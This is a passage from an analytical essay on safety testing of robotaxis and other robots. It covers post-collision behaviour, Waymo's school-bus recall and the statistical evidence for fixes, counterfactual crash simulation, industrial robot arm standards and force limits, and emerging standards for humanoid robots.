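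A test that always failed a car for breaking a barrier, or always passed it for getting free, would score both of these cars the same. The score has to depend on what would have happened if the car had stayed. One way to do this is to run each scenario twice with the same barrier, once with a hazard approaching and once without, and require different responses.

A month before the video appeared, Tesla's head of AI software told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a notable incident, 凤凰网 reports. By the 3/*n* rule, that record rules out only notable-incident rates above about one per 127,000 miles. It also depends on the definition of "notable", which might exclude hitting a row of plastic posts.

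### People trapped inside

How a car should protect its passenger after a collision depends on what is happening outside. A door that opens easily helps the passenger escape a fire, but it could also let them step into fast traffic. Locking the door protects against an attacker but delays a rescuer. In most cases, the passenger should be able to open the door from inside, and the car should warn them if something is approaching. Waymo's cars already warn passengers about approaching cyclists and other road users.

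After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymos, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). No injuries were reported. If a car loses all power, an electric latch or window may stop working, and someone unfamiliar with the car may not find the mechanical release. Waymo's Jaguar releases its door handles when a rider arrives, while the newer Ojai has a door button, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. A useful test would disconnect all power, put people who have never seen the car in each seat, in the dark, and time their exit. Another would time a firefighter opening the doors from outside.

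*Fire.* On the same night, a Waymo with passengers drove over a lit firework. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that Waymo said one of its cars had caught fire after driving over fireworks. Fire raises *S* quickly for anyone in or under the car, so at the first sign of smoke or an overheating battery, the car should stop, unlock and tell people to get out, without waiting for a remote assistant's confirmation. If someone is trapped underneath, the car may be able to do little except call the fire service and describe exactly where that person is.

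The Waymo that floated into a creek in San Antonio was empty, but a passenger would have had little time to open a door. If the cabin is dry and the water outside reaches half a metre up a door one metre wide, it presses on the door with about 1,200 newtons, roughly the weight of 125 kilograms. Someone pushing at the edge furthest from the hinges needs about half that force to open the door. At a quarter of a metre, both forces are a quarter as large. The car should therefore unlock its doors and lower its windows while the water is still shallow, before the water shorts the electrics. To test this, engineers can raise the water level around a stationary car in a tank and record the depth at which the doors unlock and the windows open.

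*An unresponsive passenger.* Sleeping robotaxi riders have prompted 911 calls. In one case, Los Angeles firefighters opened the car door and asked a man who had dozed off whether he was OK, according to The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026). Waymo's support staff can call 911 if they see an apparent medical emergency, but a sleeping person can look much like an unconscious one on camera.

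Waymo's plan gives a figure of more than 450,000 rides a week. If someone sleeps through the arrival on one ride in 1,000 and falls seriously ill on one in a million, staff would see about 450 sleepers a week and one real emergency every two weeks. Calling an ambulance for every one of them would keep crews from other patients. It makes sense to try the cabin lights and a loud voice first, then call if the rider still hasn't responded after a fixed delay, perhaps two minutes. After a collision, a silent rider is more likely to be hurt, so staff should assume an injury and call at once.

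*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandals attacking a Waymo and leaving its passenger helpless inside. A machine-written summary in the OECD's incident database, *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026), attributes similar cases to cautious programming that kept the cars from driving away. That caution protects pedestrians, because a car that pushed through a crowd whenever its software inferred an attack would eventually run someone over. Waymo lets riders ask for urgent help and sound the horn, and its staff can play a warning that the authorities are on their way, but none of these measures gets the passenger out. The most relevant test would measure how long it takes for a person to answer and for police to arrive. Waymo says it typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds, which is a long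 time for a passenger under attack.

A passenger can also be trapped in a car that won't stop. Elliot Slade says this happened to him when his Waymo sped into a construction zone (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, 2026). Waymo's "Pull over" button makes the car look for a safe place to stop, which may take a while in a closed construction zone. Engineers should test the button where there is no good place to stop.

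### How to test the response

Waymo says it tests its whole system in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. It refers readers to a 2025 white paper for its methods, and its safety plan gives no results for what the cars do after hitting someone. Cruise also published no test results for its updated collision software. To compare two companies, an outsider would need to know how many times each had placed a dummy under a car, where, and how often the wheels turned. Companies could publish this information without revealing how their software works.

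Most tests of what a car does after a collision don't need a crash. Engineers can park the car, put a dummy under it, feed the software a collision signal and see what it does. The dummy should have the weight, softness and warmth of a person, because a light foam one wouldn't resist the car's motion or show up on a heat sensor. To support a miss rate below one in 260, a developer needs about 790 placements without a miss. Eight positions, four postures, five combinations of body size and clothing, and five kinds of light and weather make 800. A perfect score would apply only to this set of placements, which might be easier than those real collisions produce. A smaller number of real impacts, with a dummy that can get caught under the car, would test whether the software detects and classifies the contact.

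Engineers can continue a simulation past the impact until someone releases the car or ten minutes have passed. The most valuable change is to deliberately give the software the wrong location for the impact. They can divide the edge of the car into 12 zones, simulate hitting a pedestrian in one, and report the impact in another. The car should stay still in all 132 mismatches. This test would have exposed Cruise's flaw without anyone having to imagine the Nissan or the fall. It also needs less accurate contact physics than an injury study does, because the car passes if its wheels don't turn.

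A collision can break or block the sensors a robot needs to decide what to do next. A car with 20 sensors has 20 possible single failures and 190 possible pairs, few enough to test all of them in simulation and a sample on a track. Waymo's cars stop, or stay stopped, when they detect that someone has tampered with their external sensors, and the same response would suit crash damage. The tests should also include sensors that still work but face the wrong way, since a camera knocked toward the sky may deliver a clear picture but miss people near the car.

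Engineers can test delayed links by repeating the same collision with remote operators' replies arriving after two, ten or 60 seconds, or never. They should also test the most important case here by sending a wrong all-clear while a dummy is under the car. This would check the companies' assurance to Senator Markey that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice.

The staff need testing too. A trainer can mix clips of a trapped dummy with clips of empty road and insert them into an ordinary shift without warning, because staff who expect a test will probably do better than they would on a busy night. To rule out a miss rate above 10 percent, the team would have to find the dummy in every one of about 30 clips that show it.

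Waymo reports that it has trained more than 11,500 first responders in California, but attendance doesn't show how well they would perform. Drills with fire crews can measure that. Testers could put a dummy under a car at an unannounced time, call one crew that has had the training and one that hasn't, and record how long each takes to reach a person at Waymo, confirm that the car can't drive, and lift it. They should separately check how the car responds to being lifted. In Zhuzhou, bystanders and police raised a robotaxi off a person by hand. A car must not try to drive when its wheels leave the ground or the angle of its sensors suddenly changes. The drill should also include a crew with no phone signal, who would need some way to disable the car themselves.

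## How is an incident turned into tests, and how is a fix shown to work?

An incident on the road usually leaves engineers with a recording of what led to the failure. They can turn the recording into a test, change the software until it passes, and update the whole fleet within days. Showing that the update has removed the danger takes much longer, because the new software may handle only that one example. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how this process can fail.

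Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly passed such buses. The Austin school district (Austin ISD) had recorded 19 passes by 20 November, according to its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025).

### From a recording to a test

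Engineers first copy the logs, the software and map versions, and any messages to and from remote staff, because a car that goes back into service may overwrite its sensor data. They then reconstruct where everyone was and how fast they were moving, and replay the scene in a simulator with the software the car was running at the time. If the old software doesn't repeat the error, the replay has left out something that mattered. Once the error recurs, they can test the new version in the same replay.

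One successful replay proves little, so engineers next vary the speeds, positions and timing. They also search past driving for similar cases and estimate how often the event will recur, as Cruise did in its three-week review in 2023. Finally, they rerun older tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything else (regression testing).

Regression testing matters here because an update caused the fault, as Waymo explained in the recall report it filed with NHTSA in December 2025. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road. The older features had caused no such trouble before the update, so a test of either part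 alone could easily have missed the problem. Waymo's engineers found it in October while analysing a rise in the number of passes.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for a bus. Regression tests for this fix should include scenes where the car should move, such as one where a bus has switched off its signals and can't get through a narrow street until the car clears it.

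If engineers search past driving for cars that stopped for a bus and set off too early, they will find the fault Waymo described but miss any car that never stopped. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that, according to the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, some cars never stopped. Searching for every time a car passed a bus with its stop arm out would find both kinds of failure, but only if the software had recognised the arm. Austin's school district can check without relying on Waymo's software, because all 519 of its buses have cameras.

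### The passes that came after the fix

Five of the 19 times a Waymo car passed a school bus were after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but that can't explain a pass on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received it. That bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

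In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of testing with two cars. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" and that its performance had materially improved since the update, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Hafezizadeh told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in total.

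These counts are small, but they are enough to indicate that the update fell well short of a tenfold improvement, unless the cars were meeting far more buses than before. The first 19 passes came at an average of 1.5 a week, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The next five came in roughly five school weeks, excluding holidays. At the old rate, we would expect 7.5 passes in that time, with a 24 percent chance of five or fewer, so the data don't show that the update helped at all. If the update had cut the rate tenfold, the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 900.

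The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of the later passes. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus on the morning of 12 January. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

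This failure looks different from the one in the recall. The car stopped correctly, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that its software classified it as blocking the bus. The software was uncertain about the signals, so it sent a query to a person, whose wrong answer led the car to move. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

There were earlier hints that the August release wasn't the only problem. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025, and any in May came three months before that release. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault. If the other seven of Austin's 19 passes had different causes, a perfect repair would have prevented at most 63 percent of the 19. This bound is rough because some passes may not have led to a citation and some of the 12 citations may have come from other cities.

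Waymo seems to have tailored its fix too narrowly to the cause it had found. The new software would pass a replay of a car that stops and then decides it is in the way. It would still pass if remote staff were giving wrong answers, because the replay doesn't involve them. Waymo would have done better to start from the outcome, a car passing a school bus with its stop arm out, and look for every way that could happen.

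In November 2026, NHTSA reopened the question of whether the fix was adequate with a recall query into 2,895 Waymos, and it has yet to decide. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The weekly rate of incidents could still have dropped a lot, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query.

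While its engineers looked for other causes, Waymo could have removed the risk by not driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, as the district had asked. Waymo refused, although it later restricted its service over floods. Its best defense is that people drive badly around buses too. Austin's cameras record more than 7,000 illegal passes a year, and five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. Waymo's 24 passes in five months equal about 0.7 percent of the illegal passes by other traffic, which is better than human drivers only if Waymos made up more than 0.7 percent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Even so, a pause of a few weeks would have been a small disruption, and worth it to find out why the fix hadn't worked.

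### When the other drivers can't react

Suppose engineers replay the January scene with software that keeps the Waymo waiting. The car that followed it past the bus in the recording still sets off at the recorded time and would probably hit the Waymo from behind, whereas a real driver would have waited or gone round.

Counterfactual simulation replays an event with one thing changed to see what would have happened instead. Its weak point is that the recorded people don't react when the vehicle acts differently. The replay may therefore show a collision that would never happen, or miss one that would. For example, a child who stayed on the kerb in the recording might have stepped out once the Waymo had stopped.

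In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Waymo's best-known study of this kind, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues examined how the company's software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They identified 107 crashes from 2008 to 2017, obtained records for 92, and kept 72. They excluded crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, for example, and didn't put the software in place of motorcyclists or lorry drivers. An outside firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing what the work was for.

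The researchers then replaced one driver at a time, giving 91 simulated roles. They timed the replacement car's approach so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted, because a car that obeys the speed limit would otherwise often have arrived too late to be in the crash. They also started it far enough back to drive normally. They ran each case five times, because the software can behave slightly differently on identical inputs, and reported the worst outcome.

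| Role of the replaced driver | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator, who made the first unexpected move | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, who had to react to it | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive because many of the original drivers had run a red light or drifted off the road, and Waymo's software is designed to do neither. The second row is a harder test. In all three of its unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind.

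Scanlon and colleagues assumed that the other driver never reacted. They consider this conservative because real drivers often brake before a crash. But they replaced only the first two parties in each collision. In the Cruise case those were the Nissan and the pedestrian, so the same method would have left out the robotaxi. They also warned that judging the software by so few crashes would risk overfitting, or tuning it to those cases at the expense of others.

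More recent work tries to model the reactions. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025), from the autonomous-driving company Nuro, finds the first moment a person could have noticed the danger, simulates many responses with different reaction times and braking, and weights each outcome by its probability. If half the responses avoid a collision, 30 percent lead to property damage and 20 percent to injury, the conflict counts as half a collision.

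The team checked the method on more than 300 reconstructed collisions and near-collisions. Its predicted total was within 1 percent of the real one, which is a good result, though errors in individual scenes could have cancelled out. Developers can also use the human models as a benchmark. When Nuro's software replaced the person responding, collisions fell to a quarter of the real number and the modelled collision risk fell by 62 percent. The team then re-simulated 250,000 miles of recorded driving with one software release. Conflicts started by the software added up to 0.4 collisions with injury and 1.7 with property damage. Because the method counts fractions of collisions, engineers can compare two releases even when neither has a definite crash.

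### Tests the developers haven't seen

A reconstructed crash can yield thousands of tests. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, built a typical rear-end scenario from 143 Chinese crashes between passenger cars. Varying the speeds of both cars, the gap between them and the front car's braking produced 60,480 cases. An optimisation program searched for the dangerous ones, with Baidu's Apollo software driving the rear car. The search occasionally moved to a safer case to avoid getting stuck on one kind of crash. It found 97 percent of the cases that ended in a crash and 84 percent of all cases classed as safety-critical.

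Those percentages apply only within the 60,480 cases. Zhou set the ranges after removing outliers from the crash data, and put every case on a dry, straight road in clear daylight. These choices suit studies of typical crashes, but they exclude the extremes, where the worst events may be. The front car also follows a fixed path, so it still cannot react to the vehicle being tested.

For the school buses, engineers could vary the make of bus, the pattern of its lights, the lane, the vehicle's distance from the bus when the stop arm comes out, the behaviour of other traffic, and the remote assistant's reply, which might be right, wrong, late or missing. The developers should see only some of these variations. Someone else, perhaps the school district, can keep two makes of bus and several combinations of lights and traffic secret until the fix is ready. Holding back whole categories is a harder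 test than holding back random cases, because the developers will usually have tried something similar to a random case.

Testers should also run the old software on the secret test. If it passes nearly every variant, the test is too easy to show whether the fix worked. Suppose instead that it fails 40 percent of them. To show with 95 percent confidence that the new version fails no more than 4 percent, a tenth of the old rate, testers need to run it on 74 randomly chosen variants without a failure.

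A secret test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If each inadequate fix has a 20 percent chance of passing, and the developers submit five different ones, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one passes. After each failure, the testers should give the developers the variants they used and write new ones.

### How long does the clean record have to be?

Even a fix that passes hidden variants has to prove itself on the road, where the variants come in their natural proportions. If the old software failed in a share *p* of its encounters, a tenfold reduction means a rate of at most *p*/10. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes about

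3 / (*p*/10) = 30/*p*

encounters without a failure. Suppose the old software passed one stopped bus in every 200 it met. The target is then one in 2,000, and each failure along the way makes the test longer.

| Failures since the fix | Encounters needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 12,600 |

The testers have to choose the number of encounters before the test starts. If they keep extending the test until the results look good, the confidence is lower than 95 percent.

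We don't know how many stopped buses Waymos meet in Austin, but we can do a similar calculation with the weekly rate. Demonstrating a tenfold reduction, from 1.5 passes a week to 0.15, would take 20 school weeks without a pass. Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December, 15 days after finishing the update. Even at the old rate, there would have been a 5 percent chance of two weeks without a pass, so two such weeks could have shown at most that the rate had fallen, not that it had fallen tenfold.

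The starting rate is uncertain. With 19 passes, its 95 percent interval is about 0.9 to 2.3 a week. If the true rate was 0.9 a week, the clean period has to last about 33 weeks.

Waymo may now have something close to the evidence it lacked. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the company says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. The last publicly reported pass was on 25 March, and the NTSB is investigating it, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Excluding the summer holidays, there were about 20 school weeks between that date and the November query.

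If every pass led to a citation, this would be fairly good evidence of a tenfold improvement in Austin. But Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, while press reports give 19 violations. If only eight passes in 19 lead to a citation, the clean period would have to last nearly 50 weeks to be equally good evidence. A clean record since March is also evidence only about the software and remote staff of 2026. It can't show that the November 2025 update worked, because cars made several more passes after it.

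### Learning from other people's incidents

Developers can also look for test cases in other companies' incidents. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic*, a University of California study, uses language models to search the crash narratives that companies file with NHTSA. One approach searches for high-risk words and for descriptions unlike the rest. In the other, the model extracts details such as who was involved, and a clustering program groups similar crashes to reveal unusual groups. The unusual cases more often involved odd behaviour by the other party, people outside vehicles, or something abnormal about the road.

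Finding scenarios this way takes little effort, but it finds only what companies wrote down. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports, so a search for "dragged" would have missed the most important case in the database. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so that fault would not appear in a crash database. Redactions also remove details that engineers need. The public version of a June 2026 report to NHTSA about a Waymo and a bus at a parking lot exit gives the time of day and the vehicles' directions, but the location is redacted, so outsiders cannot check what blocked the view.

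Near misses are more common. Developers can use dashboard-camera footage, as Roy-Singh and colleagues did, or simulate what the car would have done if a safety driver had not intervened. They can't easily find near misses that their own software failed to notice. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suspects that the school-bus passes caught on video are a small fraction of the total, because many districts have no cameras on their buses. NHTSA also thought in October 2025 that incidents like the one in Atlanta had probably happened before, given that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week.

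Companies may keep incident records private because the records can reveal how their software works. A log from one company's sensors also may not run in another's simulator. But a plain description of the scene keeps much of the record's value, and any developer can turn it into a test.

Suppose five companies each drive 20 million miles a year, and all their cars share a flaw that causes a serious incident once every 50 million miles. Each company alone would wait 2.5 years on average for its first case. Together they would see their first case after about six months, and if the company involved shared it, the other four could test for the flaw before their own cars hurt anyone.

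Secrecy also makes it harder to judge a fix. Bot Mutiny points out that NHTSA treats the total number of school-bus incidents as confidential. Outsiders know that most of the incidents came after the update, but without the total they can't calculate the rates before and after it. They could if they had a monthly count of stopped buses encountered and passed, with the software version for each.

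## What changes when the robot is not a road vehicle?

Waymo's engineers could create tests from incidents in which its cars passed school buses because a law states what a car must do near a school bus, and cameras on the buses recorded each failure. Developers of most other robots have neither a rule nor a record like this. Developers of industrial arms, the oldest kind of robot, did without both for decades because fences kept people away from the arms.

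### Behind the fence

A fenced robot arm's operating domain comes closer to being fully listable than any road vehicle's. The arm stands in one place, and the parts it handles arrive in known positions. Opening the gate triggers a switch that stops the arm, so its controller doesn't have to detect people from sensor data as a car's does. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, covers only such workplaces. Its current first part (ISO, 2025) excludes the public and allows only working adults near the machine.

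A fence around an industrial robot does not protect people working inside it. According to DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, some setup work must be done within the safeguarded space.

Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched records of US workplace deaths from 1992 to 2017 and found 41 that involved robots. Stationary robots accounted for 83 percent of these deaths. In 78 percent of the deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Sanders, Şener and Chen identified 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that US employers reported between 2015 and 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations or fractures to the head and torso. The 23 with mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures.

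Neither study can estimate the risk per hour spent near a robot arm, because nobody records how long people are within its reach. Suppose someone is inside the fence for one hour in every 1,000 that the arm works, and all the injuries happen then. The risk during that hour is 1,000 times the average over the arm's working life, so a low injury total can still mean a high risk for maintenance workers while they are inside the fence.

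In November 2023, a robotic arm at a pepper-packing plant in South Korea gripped a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. He died in hospital. According to the news agency Yonhap, he worked for a robotics company and was checking a sensor on the robot, which lifted boxes onto pallets. The plant had already postponed a test run because of trouble with that sensor. Press reports said the robot had misidentified him as a box. If so, the arm was performing its normal task on the wrong object, and the usual protection of keeping people away from the robot could not protect him, because he had to be near it to check the sensor.

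### What the 2025 revision changed

ISO replaced the 2011 edition of both parts of the standard in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions clause by clause. The second part, for companies that build an arm into a production line, now lists 22 tasks that a risk assessment must consider, up from ten, including commissioning, software integration and disposal. The Korean worker was preparing a machine for a test run, so a longer list addresses a real gap.

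The revision also sorts arms into two classes. A Class I arm has moving parts of at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres a second. All other arms are Class II. Safety functions on a Class II arm normally have to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Class I arms need only level b, which allows up to ten times as many. These figures cover faults in the safety functions but not errors by a working sensor, such as misclassifying a person as a box, which is the kind of limitation that ISO 21448 addresses for cars.

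ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot", used for light arms that work beside people without a fence, and now describes only applications as collaborative. The change matters because even a gentle arm with rounded edges becomes dangerous when it holds a knife.

### How hard may a robot press?

A robot arm without a fence will sometimes touch people, so the standard has to limit how much the contact can hurt them. ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact in a 2016 specification, most of which is now in the standard's 2025 revision. They are transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, and quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp it against something else.

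*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains where the specification's limits on contact force and pressure come from. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. The limits for sustained contact are based on those results and earlier German recommendations. For contact lasting less than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force and pressure.

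A robot's controller needs a speed limit rather than a pain threshold. To convert one into the other, the specification treats the robot and the body part as two masses, *m*_R and *m*_H, with a spring of stiffness *k* between them to represent soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, both masses move at the same speed, and the lost kinetic energy is in the spring. If *v* is the speed before impact and *F* the largest permitted force, then

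½ × [*m*_R *m*_H / (*m*_R + *m*_H)] × *v*² = *F*² / (2*k*),

which gives a maximum speed of

*v* = (*F* / √*k*) × √(1/*m*_R + 1/*m*_H).

The specification estimates *m*_R as the load plus half the robot's moving mass, so an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an *m*_R of 12 kilograms. For a human forearm, *m*_H is 2 kilograms. Clamping the forearm against a table effectively makes *m*_H infinite, because the forearm can't move away. With an invented stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre and invented force limits, the formula gives these speeds.

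| Forearm | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Free to recoil | 300 N, brief | 1.15 m/s |
| Clamped | 300 N, brief | 0.43 m/s |
| Clamped | 150 N, sustained | 0.22 m/s |

A robot that is safe when it bumps a free forearm may have to move at about a fifth of the speed where it could clamp one. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification changes the permitted force for clamping but still assumes that the body part can move. They recommend a stricter calculation, which treats the body part as fixed, wherever it can't move.

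The formula also accounts for only the energy the arm brings into the collision and leaves out the motors, which will increase the force on a clamped hand if they keep pushing. A slow robot therefore also needs a limit on how hard it pushes, or a reliable way to detect that it is pushing against a person.

Permitted force and speed are both proportional to the area of contact. If the same arm holds a tool with a quarter of the assumed contact area, the speed limit for the free forearm falls from 1.15 to 0.29 metres a second. Zanella and colleagues also note that the rule for estimating the robot's mass is too cautious in some poses and not cautious enough in others, because an arm's resistance to being pushed depends on how its joints are bent.

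Hartmann and colleagues report that, under the 2025 standard, applications that rely on force limits need measurements of force and pressure during contact, and calculation alone is no longer enough. Someone still has to choose where to measure, and if the builder overlooks a corner where a hand fits, every recorded measurement can still be within limits.

The volunteers were healthy adults, like most people in a factory. Among 100 of them, we would expect only one from the most sensitive 1 percent, so the data provide little information about extreme sensitivity, even in adults. The thresholds are close to guesses for toddlers and frail patients.

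### Freeing someone who is clamped

If a robot arm pinned a colleague, most people would press the emergency stop. This prevents further crushing but may not free the person. According to ABB's manual for one of its large industrial arms, an emergency stop cuts drive power to the joint motors. Brakes then hold the arm in place so that it doesn't fall. The 2025 revision requires an arm to hold a safe position when the power fails. That is sensible when nobody is underneath, but the same brakes can keep a person's chest pressed against a conveyor.

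Standards writers have long known about this. The contents page of the first edition (ISO, 1992) lists "Provisions for emergency movement". The current edition covers "Movement without drive power" in two clauses, one on design and one on the handbook. On many arms, a rescuer presses a button to release the brake on one joint, then pushes the arm away by hand.

Releasing the brake on a heavy arm's shoulder joint may drop the arm onto the person it was pinning, because the brake no longer holds it up against gravity. The rescuer has to know which joint to release and may need a hoist to take the weight first. A worker who read the handbook once, years ago, is unlikely to get this right while a colleague is trapped.

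In some stops, such as a monitored standstill, the power stays on and the motors hold the arm still while a safety function checks that it doesn't move. If the arm has pinned someone, an operator could then back it off by a few centimetres without having to release the brakes, but a command in the wrong direction would crush the person further. The operator faces the same choice between holding still and moving as with a robotaxi that has someone underneath, except that holding the arm still may continue to injure the person.

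Factories can test a rescue without hurting anyone. They could clamp a dummy in ten poses, cut the power, and time how long two workers from an ordinary shift take to free it. Half the trials should take place at night, when the engineer who knows the machine is off duty.

### Taking away the fence

The second part of the standard (ISO, 2025) excludes hazards from public access and mobility hazards when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform. At least one of these exclusions applies to most robots outside factories. The table compares five kinds of robots based on how they work rather than on incident counts.

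| Robot | Who may be near | What can become trapped | Is stopping safe? | Who can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Trained staff | A leg between the robot and a rack | Usually, unless it pins someone or blocks an exit | Colleagues |
| Delivery robot | Anyone on the pavement | The robot on a kerb or tram track, or a person whose way it blocks | Not on a crossing or kerb ramp | Passers-by and remote staff |
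| Robotic mower | Children, pets, wild animals | A hand, foot or animal under the deck | Yes, if the blades stop too | The owner, if at home |
| Care robot | A patient in its grip | The patient, in a sling or against a bed | Not halfway through a lift | A carer, if one is in earshot |
| Humanoid | Factory staff, later households | A person under a fallen robot, fingers in a joint | It may fall over | Someone able to lift it |

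*Warehouse robots* are the most like the fenced robot arm. The operator controls the floor, trains the staff and can paint lanes. But the leg and foot fractures in the US injury reports show that a trained adult can still end up in a robot's path. Emergency stops need the same scrutiny as on an arm, because a heavy robot that stops with its brakes on may keep a person's leg pinned against a rack.

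*Delivery robots* usually weigh too little to crush an adult, but they can trap people by standing still. In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, described crossing a busy road and finding a delivery robot motionless on the kerb ramp she needed to leave the road. The robot had probably stopped as a precaution, and it would have passed a test that recorded only contact with people.

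In 2021, the biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and her colleagues tested 18 models of robotic mower on dead hedgehogs. Every model had to touch a hedgehog before reacting to it, and none detected young ones weighing under 200 grams. Some models left larger hedgehogs unharmed, while others injured them badly. Dead hedgehogs suit this test because they can't run away, so the result depends on the machine, and because testers can put the same obstacle in front of every model. The team later worked on a standard safety test.

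The mowers' failure to detect small hedgehogs is worrying, even though a hedgehog is a poor stand-in for a child. A bumper that reacts to resistance will tend to miss anything light, low or soft, and a small hand lying in the grass is all three. Mower makers could run the same kind of trial with dummy hands and feet and publish how often the blades reach them.

*Care robots* have to touch people to be useful. If a lifting robot detects a fault while a patient is in the air, an immediate stop leaves them hanging in a sling, perhaps unable to breathe easily or call out. The robot needs a way to lower them without its main power, and it has to check that the bed is still underneath. ISO 10218 doesn't apply here either, because it excludes lifting people.

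### When stopping means falling

A humanoid or four-legged robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance. Cutting the power, the last resort on almost every other machine, stops those corrections. This fits well under a definition in the draft arm standard, which recognizes that a safe state sometimes exists only while something continuously controls the equipment (ISO, 2020).

A fall can be serious. A 60-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor has about 530 joules of potential energy. In the forearm example, tissue could absorb only 1.1 joules before reaching the force limit. The comparison is rough because most of the energy would go into the floor and the robot, but even 1 percent of it would be nearly five times that 1.1 joules.

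A robot that would fall if its power were cut needs to get into a stable position first, such as kneeling or sitting, which takes time and space. If kneeling takes two seconds and someone's foot is where the knee will go, the robot has three bad options: keep standing, kneel on the foot, or fall. Testers should run every emergency stop in the middle of a step, on a slope and with a load in the robot's hands, and measure where it lands. They should also check that the robot doesn't try to get up while someone is under it.

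No published ISO standard covers these machines yet. According to a BSI notice about the proposed standard, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, for service robots, leaves out industrial workplaces. The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025. A year later it had become a committee draft, which national experts review before a wider vote. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication would come around mid-2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* records a matching European project that began in January 2026.

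The ISO draft covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", but only in workplaces where the public is excluded or restricted. It leaves their installation to a second part, which a separate project will develop. The focus of the arm standard had to shift from the robot to the application, and a humanoid's risk probably depends even more on its task. A robot that meets the first part could still be unsuitable for carrying boiling water through a canteen.

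A separate draft for other industrial mobile robots has the same limit on who may be present. Both documents offer little guidance for a humanoid used in a home kitchen.

### Why road methods transfer poorly

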